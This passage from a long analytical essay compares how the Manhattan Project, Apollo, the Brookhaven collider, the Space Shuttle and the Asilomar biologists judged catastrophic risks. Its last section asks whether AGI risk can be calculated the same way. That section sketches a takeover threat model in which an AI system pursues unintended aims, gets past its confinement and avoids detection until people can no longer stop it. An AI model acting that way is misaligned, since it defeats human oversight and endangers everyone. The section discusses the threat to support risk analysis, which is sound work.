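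Ord suggests that, even under wartime secrecy, the project could have used two teams to check its assessment. One could have made the strongest possible case against going ahead, including that even a small remaining chance of ignition was too much. The other could have analysed the problem from scratch, without seeing the original analysis, to see whether it reached the same conclusion for the same reasons.

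Suppose that the energy-balance argument had one chance in a hundred of being wrong, and that one in ten of the mistakes that could invalidate it would also invalidate the heating argument. The chance of both failing would then be one in a thousand. Many such failures would be harmless, because the true margins could still be on the safe side. If one double failure in a thousand led to ignition, the risk would be one in a million, which is within Compton's limit. If one in a hundred did, the risk would be one in 100,000, which exceeds the limit.

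Nobody in 1945 could have said which of these numbers was closer to the truth, and the physicists may not yet have had both arguments in the form they take in LA-602. If a second team had looked for a mistake shared by both arguments and found none, the estimated risk might have fallen safely below Compton's limit, but it could not have come anywhere near 10⁻¹⁵. A government that adopted Kent's limit in 1942 would have had to stop the project however favourable Konopinski's results were.

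## How did secrecy, deadlines and the war affect the judgement?

A few scientists judged in secret, during a war, whether the weapon they were working on could ignite the atmosphere. Any of these conditions could have distorted their answer, but they did not all apply at the same time. Fear of losing the race with Germany was greatest in 1942, when Teller raised the question, and the deadline for Trinity came three years later, while secrecy lasted throughout.

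### The race with Germany

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1942. German chemists had discovered fission, and Ord notes that by April 1942 German physicists had a test reactor that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, the refugee physicists whose memorandum started the British programme, had argued that no shelter could protect people from such a bomb. They thought the best defence was to have one too, as a threat.

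But in June 1942 Germany's leaders decided against a full bomb programme, mainly because a bomb would take three or four years and other weapons needed the labour and raw materials. German physicists continued reactor research but never achieved a self-sustaining reaction. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) dates the Berkeley meeting to July 1942, so Teller raised the fear of ignition about a month after the German decision. Nobody at Berkeley knew about that decision. People who draw lessons from this, including for today's race between AI developers, stress the value of finding out whether a rival is really racing.

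Oppenheimer crossed half the country to report Teller's question, even though fear of Hitler could have led the physicists to dismiss it. *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project*, a blog essay about AI safety, calls this an admirable degree of care in a wartime race. The praise is fair, though the check required little sacrifice, because it took Bethe only a few days and a bomb was still years away. Ord worries more about wishful thinking, because the scientists knew how much the weapon would help their country.

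The race with Germany was also the main reason for accepting any risk, and that reason disappeared before the test. Late in 1944, captured papers convinced Allied investigators that Germany had no bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team, left Los Alamos at about that time, but nearly everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered ten weeks before Trinity. Daniel Ellsberg told The Real News that the American scientists then "worked harder". Einstein, who had signed a 1939 letter urging Roosevelt to act, later said he "would have done nothing" if he had known the Germans would fail.

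By July 1945, the argument that Germany might ignite the air even if the Americans stopped no longer applied either. No other country was close to having a bomb, so an American decision to wait would have removed almost all of the danger for several years. No known document shows anyone on the project reconsidering the risk after this change. If they thought the calculations had ruled ignition out, they had no reason to. That month, seventy scientists signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb before Japan had refused a chance to surrender. The petition, organised by Leo Szilard, who had first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, did not mention ignition.

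### What Hitler heard

German leaders apparently heard of a similar danger. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that he asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a fission reaction could be kept under control with absolute certainty, and that Heisenberg "had not given any final answer". According to the passage, which Ord reprints, Hitler was "plainly not delighted" that the Earth under his rule might become "a glowing star". But he joked that scientists might one day set the globe on fire, and said he would not live to see it.

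Speer's account needs care because he wrote it long after the war, much of it in prison, and had reasons to make Hitler look foolish and himself look sensible. He was also not a physicist. The reaction he describes is fission, which cannot spread through ordinary rock or air because they contain far too little uranium. Heisenberg may have been talking about a reactor running out of control, and Speer may have added the idea that the planet could burn.

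Even if every word of the passage is accurate, it doesn't support the claim, made by some who cite it, that Hitler gave up the bomb for fear of destroying the world. Speer says his reports confirmed Hitler's view that there was "not much profit in the matter", which fits the practical reasons for the decision in June. Germany is therefore a poor example of a state that stopped a weapons programme because it might cause a global catastrophe.

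### Potsdam and the date of the test

By the summer of 1945 the Americans had a new deadline. Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam to discuss postwar Europe and the war with Japan, and his advisers wanted him to know whether the bomb worked before negotiations began. Groves ordered the test for 16 July. According to Carr, the project would not postpone the test whatever happened.

This deadline cannot have rushed the main work on ignition. Bethe made his estimate in 1942, and Konopinski seems to have started his more careful calculation in 1943. The only evidence of work in the last weeks is Hamming's story about checking the arithmetic. If the story is true, a mistake found then would have left very little time to decide what to do.

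The schedule may have had more to do with the lack of a measurement of nitrogen fusion. After the war, Zucker's team at Oak Ridge needed about a year and a half to develop the equipment and build a suitable cyclotron. A similar effort begun early in 1943 might have given an answer before Trinity. But the project needed the big magnets at Oak Ridge to separate uranium, and Los Alamos gave low priority to nearly everything except the fission bomb. There is no sign that anyone proposed the measurement and was refused. The physicists may simply have thought the worst-case calculation made it unnecessary.

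### Who knew about the danger

*The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* names eight theorists at the Berkeley meeting besides Oppenheimer. Oppenheimer told Compton of the danger, and Conant and Fermi also knew of it before the test. Groves had heard of it by the night of the test, when Fermi's bets annoyed him. Many of the people who built the bomb knew much less. Carr describes an Albuquerque construction firm whose 200 workers spent 30 days at a stretch building the test site without learning what it was for.

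It is less clear who in Washington knew about the question. Ellsberg found no historical evidence that the scientists had ever told civilian authorities about it, and he took this to mean that they had decided among themselves that the risk was acceptable. But Robert Serber, one of the theorists at Berkeley, wrote in his 1992 edition of *The Los Alamos Primer* that the idea had somehow got into a document that went to Washington. By his account, somebody there noticed it every so often and the scientists were asked about it again.

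Serber wrote fifty years later and did not identify the document. It may have been Oppenheimer's secret memorandum of 20 August 1942, but the only evidence for this is the memorandum's date and likely readers.

Both men could be right. Conant was a civilian who helped run the bomb programme from Washington, so Ellsberg was wrong if Conant counts as a civilian authority. But if Ellsberg meant the president, the secretary of war or Congress, no known evidence from before Trinity contradicts him. Truman did not learn the details of the bomb until he became president in April 1945.

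After the war, at least one written statement about ignition reached the War Department, in a letter from Teller to Fermi about the hydrogen bomb. The letter is in files kept by two assistants to the secretary of war.

Even on Serber's account, officials only came across an alarming sentence and asked the scientists whether it was true. They did not weigh the risk and decide to accept it. The scientists who answered had made the calculation themselves or were close colleagues of those who had.

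Ord's history contains two examples of what can go wrong when nobody outside a group checks its work. For two years the American programme assumed that a uranium bomb should use slow neutrons, until the British told them that such a bomb would blow itself apart before most of the uranium could react. German physicists mismeasured how well graphite slows neutrons and ruled it out for their reactors. The British had made the same mistake and the Americans corrected it, but nobody corrected the Germans, so they continued to depend on heavy water from a single plant, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

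In both cases able physicists made a fairly simple mistake and did not go back to check it. The British and American programmes could correct each other because they started separately and later shared their results. No separate team is known to have checked the ignition calculation in this way before Trinity. Some physicists from the British team were at Los Alamos by 1944, but they were working alongside the Americans and were no longer independent.

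### The reactor in Chicago

Later in 1942 Compton had to judge another danger. His laboratory planned to build the first nuclear reactor in a forest outside Chicago, but a labour dispute delayed the building for it. Fermi told him that they could safely build the reactor under the stands of a disused football ground at the University of Chicago, in the middle of a city of more than three million people. Compton agreed, this time without waiting for anyone's permission.

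Compton explained in *Atomic Quest* that he did not ask the university's president, Robert Hutchins, because Hutchins was a lawyer who could not judge the physics. The only answer Hutchins could responsibly have given was no, and Compton believed that would have been wrong, so he took the responsibility himself.

Compton did tell the committee in charge of the bomb programme in mid-November, as construction was about to begin. Conant reportedly turned white. Groves had serious doubts but did not intervene.

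Fermi had good reasons for confidence. A reactor is stable, or critical, when each fission causes, on average, exactly one more. Above that level, if all the neutrons came out at once, the reaction could grow too fast for anyone to control. But about 0.65 percent of the neutrons from uranium-235 emerge seconds or minutes after the fission. As long as the reactor exceeds the critical level by less than that, the reaction cannot grow without these late neutrons, so operators have time to push in rods that absorb neutrons. On 2 December Fermi let the reactor exceed the critical level by about 0.06 percent. The reaction doubled roughly every two minutes, and he shut it down without trouble.

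The physicists could also approach the danger in stages. They measured the neutrons as they added each layer of uranium and graphite, and used the results to predict when the reactor would become critical. If the readings had differed from the prediction, they could have stopped building. They couldn't approach ignition of the atmosphere in stages like this, and had to rely entirely on theory.

Compton's two judgements are hard to compare directly. He wanted firm proof that a bomb could not ignite the air, because that would endanger everyone on Earth. In Chicago he accepted the reactor's risk to part of the city, based on a well-understood argument and Fermi's reputation. But the reactor decision shows how urgency could affect who made a decision, because Compton left out the one person whose job was to protect the university, expecting that person to refuse.

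### Fallout from Trinity

Radioactive fallout was a much more likely danger than ignition, and the schedule directly affected how the project handled it. The bomb would suck up hundreds of tons of earth, and radioactive material would stick to the dust and drift downwind. In June 1945 two Los Alamos physicists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, warned that dust falling from the cloud could be dangerous. But about three weeks before the test, Oppenheimer wrote that "even the most extreme assumptions" showed no community would receive a serious dose. He also thought nobody outside the area the project controlled would be measurably exposed.

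Two days before the test, the doctors responsible for safety met at the base camp and set the highest acceptable dose over two weeks at 75 roentgens (R), the unit of radiation exposure then in use. Carr notes that the US Department of Energy now limits its workers to about 5 R a year. The doctors also raised the threshold for considering evacuation to 15 R an hour. Carr doesn't give the earlier threshold, but on the morning of the test an Army agent described a reading of 6.5 R an hour as "dangerously close" to the evacuation threshold, so he may have been working from a lower figure.

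Secrecy conflicted with safety. Groves's staff had scheduled the explosion for 4 a.m., when most people nearby would be asleep and fewer would see it. In case they had to move people, they had also prepared a false press release saying that an ammunition dump containing gas shells had exploded. The Army did not warn the ranchers beforehand, because they would then have known that something was about to happen.

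A thunderstorm arrived on the night of the test. Exploding the bomb at 4 a.m. could have badly contaminated the surroundings, because rain would have concentrated the fallout on a small area. Waiting for another day would have left Truman without an answer at the start of his talks. Oppenheimer and Groves waited about an hour and a half, until the forecaster, Jack Hubbard, considered the weather "possible but not ideal". The delay meant that more people would be awake to see the flash, so they gave up some secrecy for safety while keeping the date.

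The cloud split into three parts. The highest drifted northeast and left detectable contamination over an area about 100 miles long and 30 miles wide. The table gives some of the readings and estimates that Carr collected from the project's records.

| Place | Time | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Canyon about 20 miles northeast of the bomb | 8:30 a.m. on the day | 20 R an hour |
| Seven miles east of the hamlet of Bingham | 9:05 a.m. on the day | 15 R an hour |
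| Bomb crater | The next day | 800 R an hour |
| Ranch house near Bingham | Total over four weeks | 60 R |
| Ratliff family's ranch | Total over six weeks | 49.4 R |

Magee, who had helped write the warning in June, took the reading in the canyon. It was above the evacuation level, but Joseph Hoffman, the only person with authority to order an evacuation, believed the areas with high readings were uninhabited. In fact, a couple named Ratliff lived about a mile from the canyon with their young grandson. The project had tried to map every household in the area but missed theirs. Two of the doctors found the family the next day and decided not to move them, because the radiation at the house was relatively low.

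It had rained on the evening after the test, and the doctors thought the rain had carried radioactive material into the Ratliffs' drinking water. The family had no reason to avoid the water, because officials had announced that munitions had exploded accidentally and that nobody had been hurt.

Carr found no record of obvious injuries to people, but the Ratliffs' two house dogs developed raw and bleeding feet. In December the government bought 75 cattle from two ranches, many of them with damaged skin. "We were just damn lucky," Louis Hempelmann, the doctor in charge of radiological safety, said decades later.

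The long-term harm is harder to establish. About 65,000 people lived in the counties most at risk, and later estimates suggest that fallout caused several hundred cancers. But the National Cancer Institute concluded in 2020 that the doses were too uncertain to give a firm figure. Monitoring in 1945 covered only part of the affected area, so *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests* (2023) estimates the fallout from historical weather data and a model of how radioactive particles travel, settle and wash out in rain. Congress left New Mexicans out of the 1990 law that compensated people downwind of the later tests in Nevada, and did not include them until 2025.

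In both Oppenheimer's letter about fallout and LA-602, Los Alamos scientists claimed to have allowed for the worst. Within hours of the test, the "most extreme assumptions" about fallout proved too mild, at least in predicting that nobody outside would be measurably exposed. The error shows that a respected director could be sincerely wrong about what his worst case covered. It doesn't cast much doubt on the physics of nitrogen, which is far simpler than predicting wind, rain and dust.

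The project also had stronger reasons to be careful about ignition than about fallout. Ignition would have killed the scientists, the generals and their families, while fallout mostly threatened a few ranching families who did not know about the test. The physicists could settle the ignition question by calculation without delaying anything, but better protection from fallout meant waiting for suitable weather, warning people or moving them. The two cases therefore give no reason to expect that a group careful about dangers to itself will be as careful about dangers to strangers.

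### Bridgman's letter

After the war, Bridgman, who was outside the project, warned Bethe about the underwater test at Bikini. He admitted he knew little nuclear physics, but he thought even the best minds lacked the imagination to foresee what might happen "when we push far into new territory". He wrote that, to an outsider, the argument for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked "exceedingly weak".

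Bridgman was more afraid of a public backlash than of the test destroying the world, which he did not really expect. If people later learned that scientists had relied on flimsy evidence, they might turn against science as a whole and suppress its freedom. Even if the physicists were right about the sea, they could lose the public's trust if they appeared careless or had kept their reasoning to themselves.

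Bridgman's argument from lack of imagination is weaker, because it would count against nearly any new experiment. Bethe had specific reasons for thinking that water could not ignite, and Bridgman did not find a fault in them. But Bridgman's lack of expertise mattered less on the question of who may run a risk on everyone's behalf, because nuclear physicists are not specially qualified to answer it.

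Groves received the letter, but it led to no known change in the tests. The war was over and no other country had a bomb, so neither a race with Germany nor the fighting in the Pacific can explain the decision to go ahead. On 25 July 1946 the Navy exploded the bomb 90 feet under water. The sea did not ignite, but radioactive spray contaminated the target ships so badly that the Navy could not clean them. The chemist Glenn Seaborg, who later chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, called the explosion "the world's first nuclear disaster." The Navy cancelled a third test planned for the following year.

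### If the answer had been bad

Because the ignition calculations came out favourably, nobody had to choose between the bomb and the safety of the world. Compton said he would have stopped, but he said so after the war, and by July 1945 the decision was no longer his. Groves is not known to have said what he would have done. His behaviour over the reactor and the storm suggests he would accept some danger to other people to keep the project on time, but he might have treated a danger to everyone differently.

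An inconclusive answer would have been the hardest to deal with, especially late in the project. If Konopinski had reported in 1943 that he could not rule out ignition, the physicists could have asked for measurements of nitrogen while the factories went on producing uranium and plutonium. They would not yet have had to decide whether to stop the test, because there was no bomb to test. In 1945 the same report would have reached people who had spent nearly $2 billion and had a president waiting for news.

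Cancelling Trinity would not have removed the danger by then. Los Alamos was so sure of its other design, the uranium bomb, that it planned to drop that bomb without a full test, and it too would have heated the air. The cruiser *Indianapolis* left San Francisco with parts of the uranium bomb on 16 July, a few hours after the explosion in New Mexico. To avoid the danger, Groves would have had to recall the ship and persuade Truman to give up both weapons during a war, on the basis of a calculation that hardly anyone in Washington could check.

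## Have other large state projects judged such risks in the same way?

Apollo, a particle collider and the Space Shuttle give some idea of whether the Los Alamos physicists judged risk as large state projects usually do. Biologists who stopped their own experiments in 1974 provide a contrast. Los Alamos never had to choose between its schedule and the safety of the world. NASA came closer to that choice in 1969, because it couldn't prove that the Moon was free of dangerous microbes and President Kennedy had promised a landing before the decade ended.

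### Germs from the Moon

The warning came from outside NASA. In 1960 a board of the National Academy of Sciences advised precautions against bringing living things back from other worlds, and in 1962 it wrote that destructive alien organisms could be "a disaster of enormous significance to mankind". Most scientists expected the Moon to be lifeless. The astronomer Carl Sagan also thought lunar microbes very unlikely, but feared that if any reached the Earth they might multiply explosively. According to *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (Carter, 2001), NASA took little notice until Senator Margaret Chase Smith asked about the danger at a budget hearing in 1963.

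Some of the people who pressed NASA had legal power over it. The Public Health Service warned in 1965 that it would not let the astronauts back into the country unless NASA changed its plans for recovering them. Congress then paid for a laboratory in Houston to keep the crew, their spacecraft and the rocks sealed in during tests. The ignition question received no such outside scrutiny before Trinity.

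In February 1966 NASA's deputy administrator told Congress that although the probability was very low, "we, of course, must not take any risks". A month later George Mueller, who ran the manned flights, put the chance of bringing back deadly material at one in a hundred million. Later that year he told another hearing that it was one in a billion, which he called the biologists' best estimate. Carter noted the tenfold change but found no reason for it. Nobody had yet examined a rock from the Moon, so it is hard to see what calculation could have produced either number.

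The weakest point in the quarantine was the landing at sea. The capsule would float in warm Pacific water, and the crew would overheat unless a fan drew in outside air and blew cabin air out. Then someone would have to open the hatch. An interagency committee overseeing the quarantine wanted the recovery ship to lift the capsule aboard unopened, with the crew inside. NASA refused. The agency's own history, *When Biospheres Collide* (2015), explains that eight-foot swells could put a load of 44,000 pounds on cranes limited to 32,000.

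The committee also asked for a filter on the air vent. One that caught 99.9 percent of bacteria would have cut the airflow by about 83 percent, and a fan strong enough to compensate would have added about 470 pounds to the spacecraft. NASA rejected the filter as impractical. Wolf Vishniac, a microbiologist who represented the National Academy on the committee, suggested that swimmers attach a filter and a fan to the outside after splashdown, but NASA thought this was too dangerous for the swimmers.

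NASA relied instead on cleaning the air during the flight home. Canisters that removed carbon dioxide also trapped 43 to 50 percent of the dust particles each time the air passed through. In 63 hours the air would pass through more than 470 times. The engineers calculated that virtually no dust would be left, apparently 10⁻⁹⁰ percent of the original amount.

That figure applied only to dust floating in the air. NASA expected lunar dust to float in weightlessness, as other debris had on earlier flights, but Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin found that it clung to whatever it touched, including their spacesuits. Their improvised vacuum cleaner didn't remove it well. This is the kind of model flaw that Ord and his colleagues warned about. Dust stuck to a wall is less likely to blow out of a vent, so the mistake was partly in the safe direction, but the astronauts could still have carried dust out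 on their bodies.

### What NASA waived

The agencies had given up most of their power two years before the landing. In August 1967 they agreed not to interfere with the lunar programme unless every member of the committee recommended it. NASA was a member, so it could veto any interference. In return, NASA promised to consult the committee before doing anything that might weaken the quarantine, except where the safety of the mission required it.

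In April 1969 the committee's chairman, David Sencer, wrote to the head of NASA that opening the capsule at sea violated the whole idea of containment. The committee had considered asking for a delay, but according to Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, it decided to ask for a filter on the first flight, but only if fitting one would not hold up the launch. In May it dropped the filter requirement for that flight. Carter writes that Sencer did not want to be remembered as the man who stopped America from reaching the Moon on time, though NASA's history gives this only as a possible motive. Vishniac complained that Apollo was moving at a pace the committee could not stop.

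During a full rehearsal in March 1969, no section of the Houston laboratory finished its work without a break in containment. The leader of an earlier inspection suggested testing the building with the microbe that causes Q fever, an illness that disables people for several days but rarely kills them. The managers objected, and the committee did not want to risk making much of Houston ill. A team inspected the laboratory in May and listed the changes it needed. NASA then certified that it had made them, and nobody went back to check. An official signed the last certificate less than 24 hours before the astronauts splashed down.

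On 24 July the capsule vented its air and the crew climbed out into a raft. Their isolation suits held salt water when they took them off, so the suits had probably leaked. Two breaks in containment at the laboratory later sent six workers into quarantine. In *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes?*, the historian Degroot (2023) contrasts NASA's assurances that nothing could escape with what happened. IFLScience quotes his conclusion that the quarantine "looked like a success only because it was not needed". John Rummel, who later held the NASA post responsible for preventing such contamination, said "we would have been toast" if the Moon had harboured organisms able to breed in the sea.

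Many people at NASA thought the quarantine was absurd. Christopher Kraft, who directed its flight controllers, called it "stupid, disgusting and politically mandatory" and blamed "a few scientists crying wolf". The tests found no harmful organisms, and NASA stopped isolating crews after Apollo 14. Kraft was right about the Moon, but nobody had enough evidence in July 1969 to know that. He had good reasons to expect the Moon to be lifeless, but no worst-case calculation like the one in LA-602.

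According to NASA's history, when the agency had to choose between protecting three astronauts from a fairly likely accident and protecting everyone else from a very unlikely disaster, it consistently protected the astronauts. John Stonesifer, who worked on the recovery, thought this was because NASA didn't believe the disaster would happen. Mueller's odds of one in a billion are a poor defence of the choice. About 3.6 billion people were alive in 1969, so a one-in-a-billion chance of killing them all amounts to 3.6 expected deaths, more than the whole crew. The choice makes sense if the managers privately thought the risk was far smaller than Mueller had told Congress, or if they thought a sealed capsule would barely have reduced it.

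Like ignition, a plague from the Moon would have threatened the project's own staff, so sharing the danger doesn't guarantee that a project will put caution first. The disruption that caution would cause may explain more of the difference. Bethe's first check delayed nothing, while the committee was asking NASA to redesign a spacecraft a few months before launch.

### The Brookhaven collider

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government laboratory near New York, was about to start a machine that would smash gold nuclei together at higher energies than any before it. Newspapers and magazines asked whether it might destroy the Earth. The laboratory's director appointed a committee of physicists, Busza and colleagues, to answer. Dar and colleagues wrote a review for CERN, the European laboratory, which was planning similar experiments.

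Both groups concentrated on strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. Unlike a nitrogen nucleus, a negatively charged strangelet would attract nuclei, absorb them and grow, and if it stayed negative it might eventually consume the planet. This could happen only if strange matter were stable, if negatively charged lumps of it existed, and if the collider made one that survived long enough to reach ordinary matter. Kent reports that physicists generally found the theoretical arguments against the earlier conditions convincing.

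The reviewers also had evidence that nobody had at Los Alamos. Cosmic rays have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years, and some of the collisions resemble those in the collider. If such collisions readily made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would no longer exist. Busza and colleagues used its survival to calculate upper bounds on the risk from ten years of experiments, under three sets of assumptions about how strangelets form. Dar and colleagues instead used the rate at which astronomers see stars explode. The table gives their bounds and the expected deaths, in a world of six billion people, if the risk were equal to the final bound.

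| Review | First bound | Final bound | Expected deaths at the final bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busza and colleagues, most favourable assumptions | 2 in 10 billion | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Busza and colleagues, intermediate result | 2 in 100,000 | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Busza and colleagues, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Dar and colleagues, rapid destruction | 2 in 100 million | unchanged | 120 |

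Busza and colleagues wrote in their first version that even the two weaker bounds left "a comfortable margin of error". One of these bounds was 1 in 10,000, which means up to 600,000 expected deaths. Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. But that is 50 million ten-year runs, and at a risk of 2 in 100 million per run, the collider would be more likely than not to destroy the Earth in that time.

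Kent later guessed at how the physicists went wrong. On their most cautious assumptions, if the collider were almost certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The chance of the Moon surviving that is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or practically zero, so its survival seems very reassuring. But if the collider had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, cosmic rays would have made only about one dangerous strangelet, and the Moon would have had a 37 percent chance of surviving. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a large risk but is weak evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000.

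Kent accepted that the true risk might well be zero, but he objected to calling a bound safe without asking how many deaths it allowed. Alvaro de Rujula, who led the CERN panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. But without a calculation of that kind, nobody can say whether a bound of 2 in 100 million is small enough.

After Kent complained, Busza and colleagues removed the reassuring words. In the revised paper, they said that they did not attempt to decide what risk was acceptable, and stressed that the theoretical arguments were compelling on their own. Kent allows that this position may be defensible, but points out that the laboratory first made a different case to the public.

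As he understood it, the US government had approved the experiments based partly on the first version, and he knew of no effort by Brookhaven to seek approval again. The collider started in 2000, and in April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the uncorrected paper. The correction probably made little difference to the real danger, but it removed one of the grounds on which officials had agreed to the experiments.

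Brookhaven was not under wartime pressure, and Kent thought that further theoretical work, perhaps with a cautious programme of preliminary experiments, could almost certainly have tightened the bounds a great deal. He wanted laboratories to agree on acceptable limits well in advance and to involve experts with no stake in the result. His own paper also mistakenly doubled the most alarming of Busza and colleagues' bounds, an error he corrected only in 2015, after a reader queried the figures.

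### The Space Shuttle

Engineers and managers at NASA disagreed widely about the risk of losing a Space Shuttle, though such a loss could not have destroyed the world. On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman, who had worked under Bethe at Los Alamos, served on the presidential commission that investigated. In an appendix to its report he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from management.

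At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose one. Feynman compared this rate with the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, of which about 1 in 25 had failed. He thought great care might bring the rate down to 1 in 100. By the end of the program, NASA had lost two of 135 shuttle flights, or about 1 in 68.

The engineers disagreed among themselves. Feynman reported that engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put the chance of a main engine failure at 1 in 300, while those at the manufacturer put it at 1 in 10,000. The Marshall engineers' managers put it at 1 in 100,000. When Feynman asked how they could be so confident, officials assumed the reliability they needed, answering that because the Shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

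Feynman also found managers misusing the term "safety factor". Hot gas had partly eaten through rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Tests showed that a seal would fail only if the damage went three times as deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion showed that something was wrong. A safety factor of three based on damage that nobody understands gives less assurance than the factor of 1.6 in LA-602, which rested on deliberately pessimistic assumptions.

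The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched, engineers at the company that made its boosters advised against flying in such cold weather, because cold stiffened the boosters' seals. NASA officials challenged this advice, and the company's managers overruled their engineers. Challenger launched the next morning, and a seal failed.

The Los Alamos papers show no such gap between engineers and managers, and no known document shows Groves or Oppenheimer quoting a lower risk than the theorists did. The Shuttle's managers also had 24 earlier flights to learn from and a warning in the damaged seals. A project whose first success might end the world could not count on such warnings.

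### The biologists who paused

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His colleagues feared that the altered bacteria might escape, so he did not go ahead. The National Academy of Sciences asked him to lead a committee on the danger. In 1974 the committee called for a moratorium on certain experiments, and biologists kept to it, though many disagreed with it.

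In 1975 scientists, lawyers and officials met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next, and twelve journalists were invited. The meeting allowed most of the work to resume under strict rules and ruled out the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health then made the rules a condition of its grants. AI Impacts quotes Berg as saying in 2015 that the committee privately thought the experiments carried "little or no risk", but nobody could say the risk was zero. By 2007 he thought they had overestimated the danger, but caution had been sensible when they had no data.

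At Asilomar, as with Apollo, the experts thought the danger remote and could not calculate it, but the biologists stopped while NASA went ahead. Stopping was easier for the biologists because they worked in many small laboratories, the pause covered only some of their experiments, they could resume within a year or so, and no president had promised the results by a certain date. Asilomar shows that scientists can stop when they don't know how large a risk is, but it is weak evidence that a large state project would do the same.

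### How far the cases agree

The table sets the four cases beside atmospheric ignition.

| Case | Who raised the danger | Who judged it | Limit set beforehand | Did the schedule win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition | Teller, a member of the project | The project's own theorists | None known from the time | Never tested |
| Apollo quarantine | Outside scientists | NASA and a committee it could veto | A promise of no risk, but no number | Yes |
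| Brookhaven collider | The press and the public | Physicists chosen by the laboratories | None | It started without a new approval |
| Space Shuttle | Engineers | Managers | Design rules that managers relaxed | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists in the field | Mostly biologists | None, but work stopped first | No |

People with a stake in the work consistently had the main say in judging its danger. This was true even of the biologists, since Berg led the committee that considered experiments like his own. This is largely because the people who understand a new danger are usually those who work on it. But Apollo shows that bringing in outsiders is not enough. Sencer's committee found real faults in the quarantine, but it could not stop a launch without NASA's consent, and NASA overrode it.

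None of these groups is known to have set a numerical limit on a global risk before starting its assessment. The closest thing to such a limit, Compton's three in a million, first appeared in print 14 years after Trinity. Without a limit, they could call almost any low figure reassuring. Mueller did so with two different figures, and the collider physicists did so with bounds that differed by a factor of more than 100,000.

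The schedule seems to have mattered most when caution was disruptive. Checking the ignition calculation and pausing some DNA experiments caused little disruption, whereas a safer splashdown or a later Shuttle launch would have held up a national programme. The pattern is plausible, but a handful of cases can't establish it.

These cases are also not a random sample. Historians study the Shuttle estimates because Challenger was lost, and Castle Bravo is famous because of its error. If managers accept a warning and fix the problem, few people hear of it, so well-known cases probably exaggerate how often managers put the schedule ahead of a warning. Even a deliberate search can miss important examples. AI Impacts found five cases but missed Apollo, which a reader then suggested in a comment.

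The historical record is also biased in the opposite direction, because nobody would be left to write the history of a project that killed everyone. The good outcomes so far are therefore weaker evidence of good judgement than they seem. If the first atomic test, the Moon landing, the collider and the DNA experiments had each carried a one in ten chance of catastrophe, the world would still have had about a 66 percent chance of surviving all four.

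## Could the risk from AGI be calculated as this one was?

The physicists of the 1940s could work out the danger of atmospheric ignition on paper because they could name the reaction they feared, trusted the laws that governed it, and could replace an unknown input with its worst plausible value. They could also measure how far the result was from ignition, and other physicists could repeat the work once the secrecy ended. AI researchers have some of these advantages in part, but none in full.

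### The mechanism and the laws

Teller asked about particular nuclei colliding in air. He, Konopinski and Marvin could answer most of the question by studying nitrogen, because the other nuclei in air were less dangerous. The mechanism feared for AGI is more general. A system with aims its developers did not intend would gain enough power to pursue them against human resistance, and could do so in many ways. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that AI could design viruses or carry out devastating cyberattacks. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he added that there were "countless other ways".

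Ruling out one of these ways does little to rule out the others. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggests that a much smarter system might trick someone into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist with a doctorate in microbiology, thinks such an attempt would probably fail, because every ingredient, temperature and step has to be right. If Xing is correct, people have less to fear from viruses, but he hasn't addressed the other ways.

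Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raised a broader objection when she told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable. This is a fair complaint about confident predictions of extinction, though it applies equally to confident predictions of safety. One possible reply is that a weak chess player can expect to lose to a champion without being able to name the winning move. But that expectation rests on a long record of games, whereas nobody, as AI Impacts points out, has ever dealt with an intelligence more capable than all humans.

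Weaver and Wood found conditions that any spreading reaction had to meet, so they did not need to list every way the air might burn. AI researchers could try something similar. To take control, a system would probably have to act against its developers' intentions, get past whatever confined it and avoid detection until people could no longer stop it. A developer who could show that one of these was impossible would not need to list every route to disaster. So far, developers can support such claims only with test results and observations, which do not amount to proof.

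The risk from AGI cannot be calculated in the same way because developers have no tested law for predicting what aims a model will have after a given course of training. Konopinski and his colleagues could calculate what would happen in air at 116 billion degrees, a temperature nobody had ever produced, because physicists had tested the laws of radiation and electrical repulsion in other conditions.

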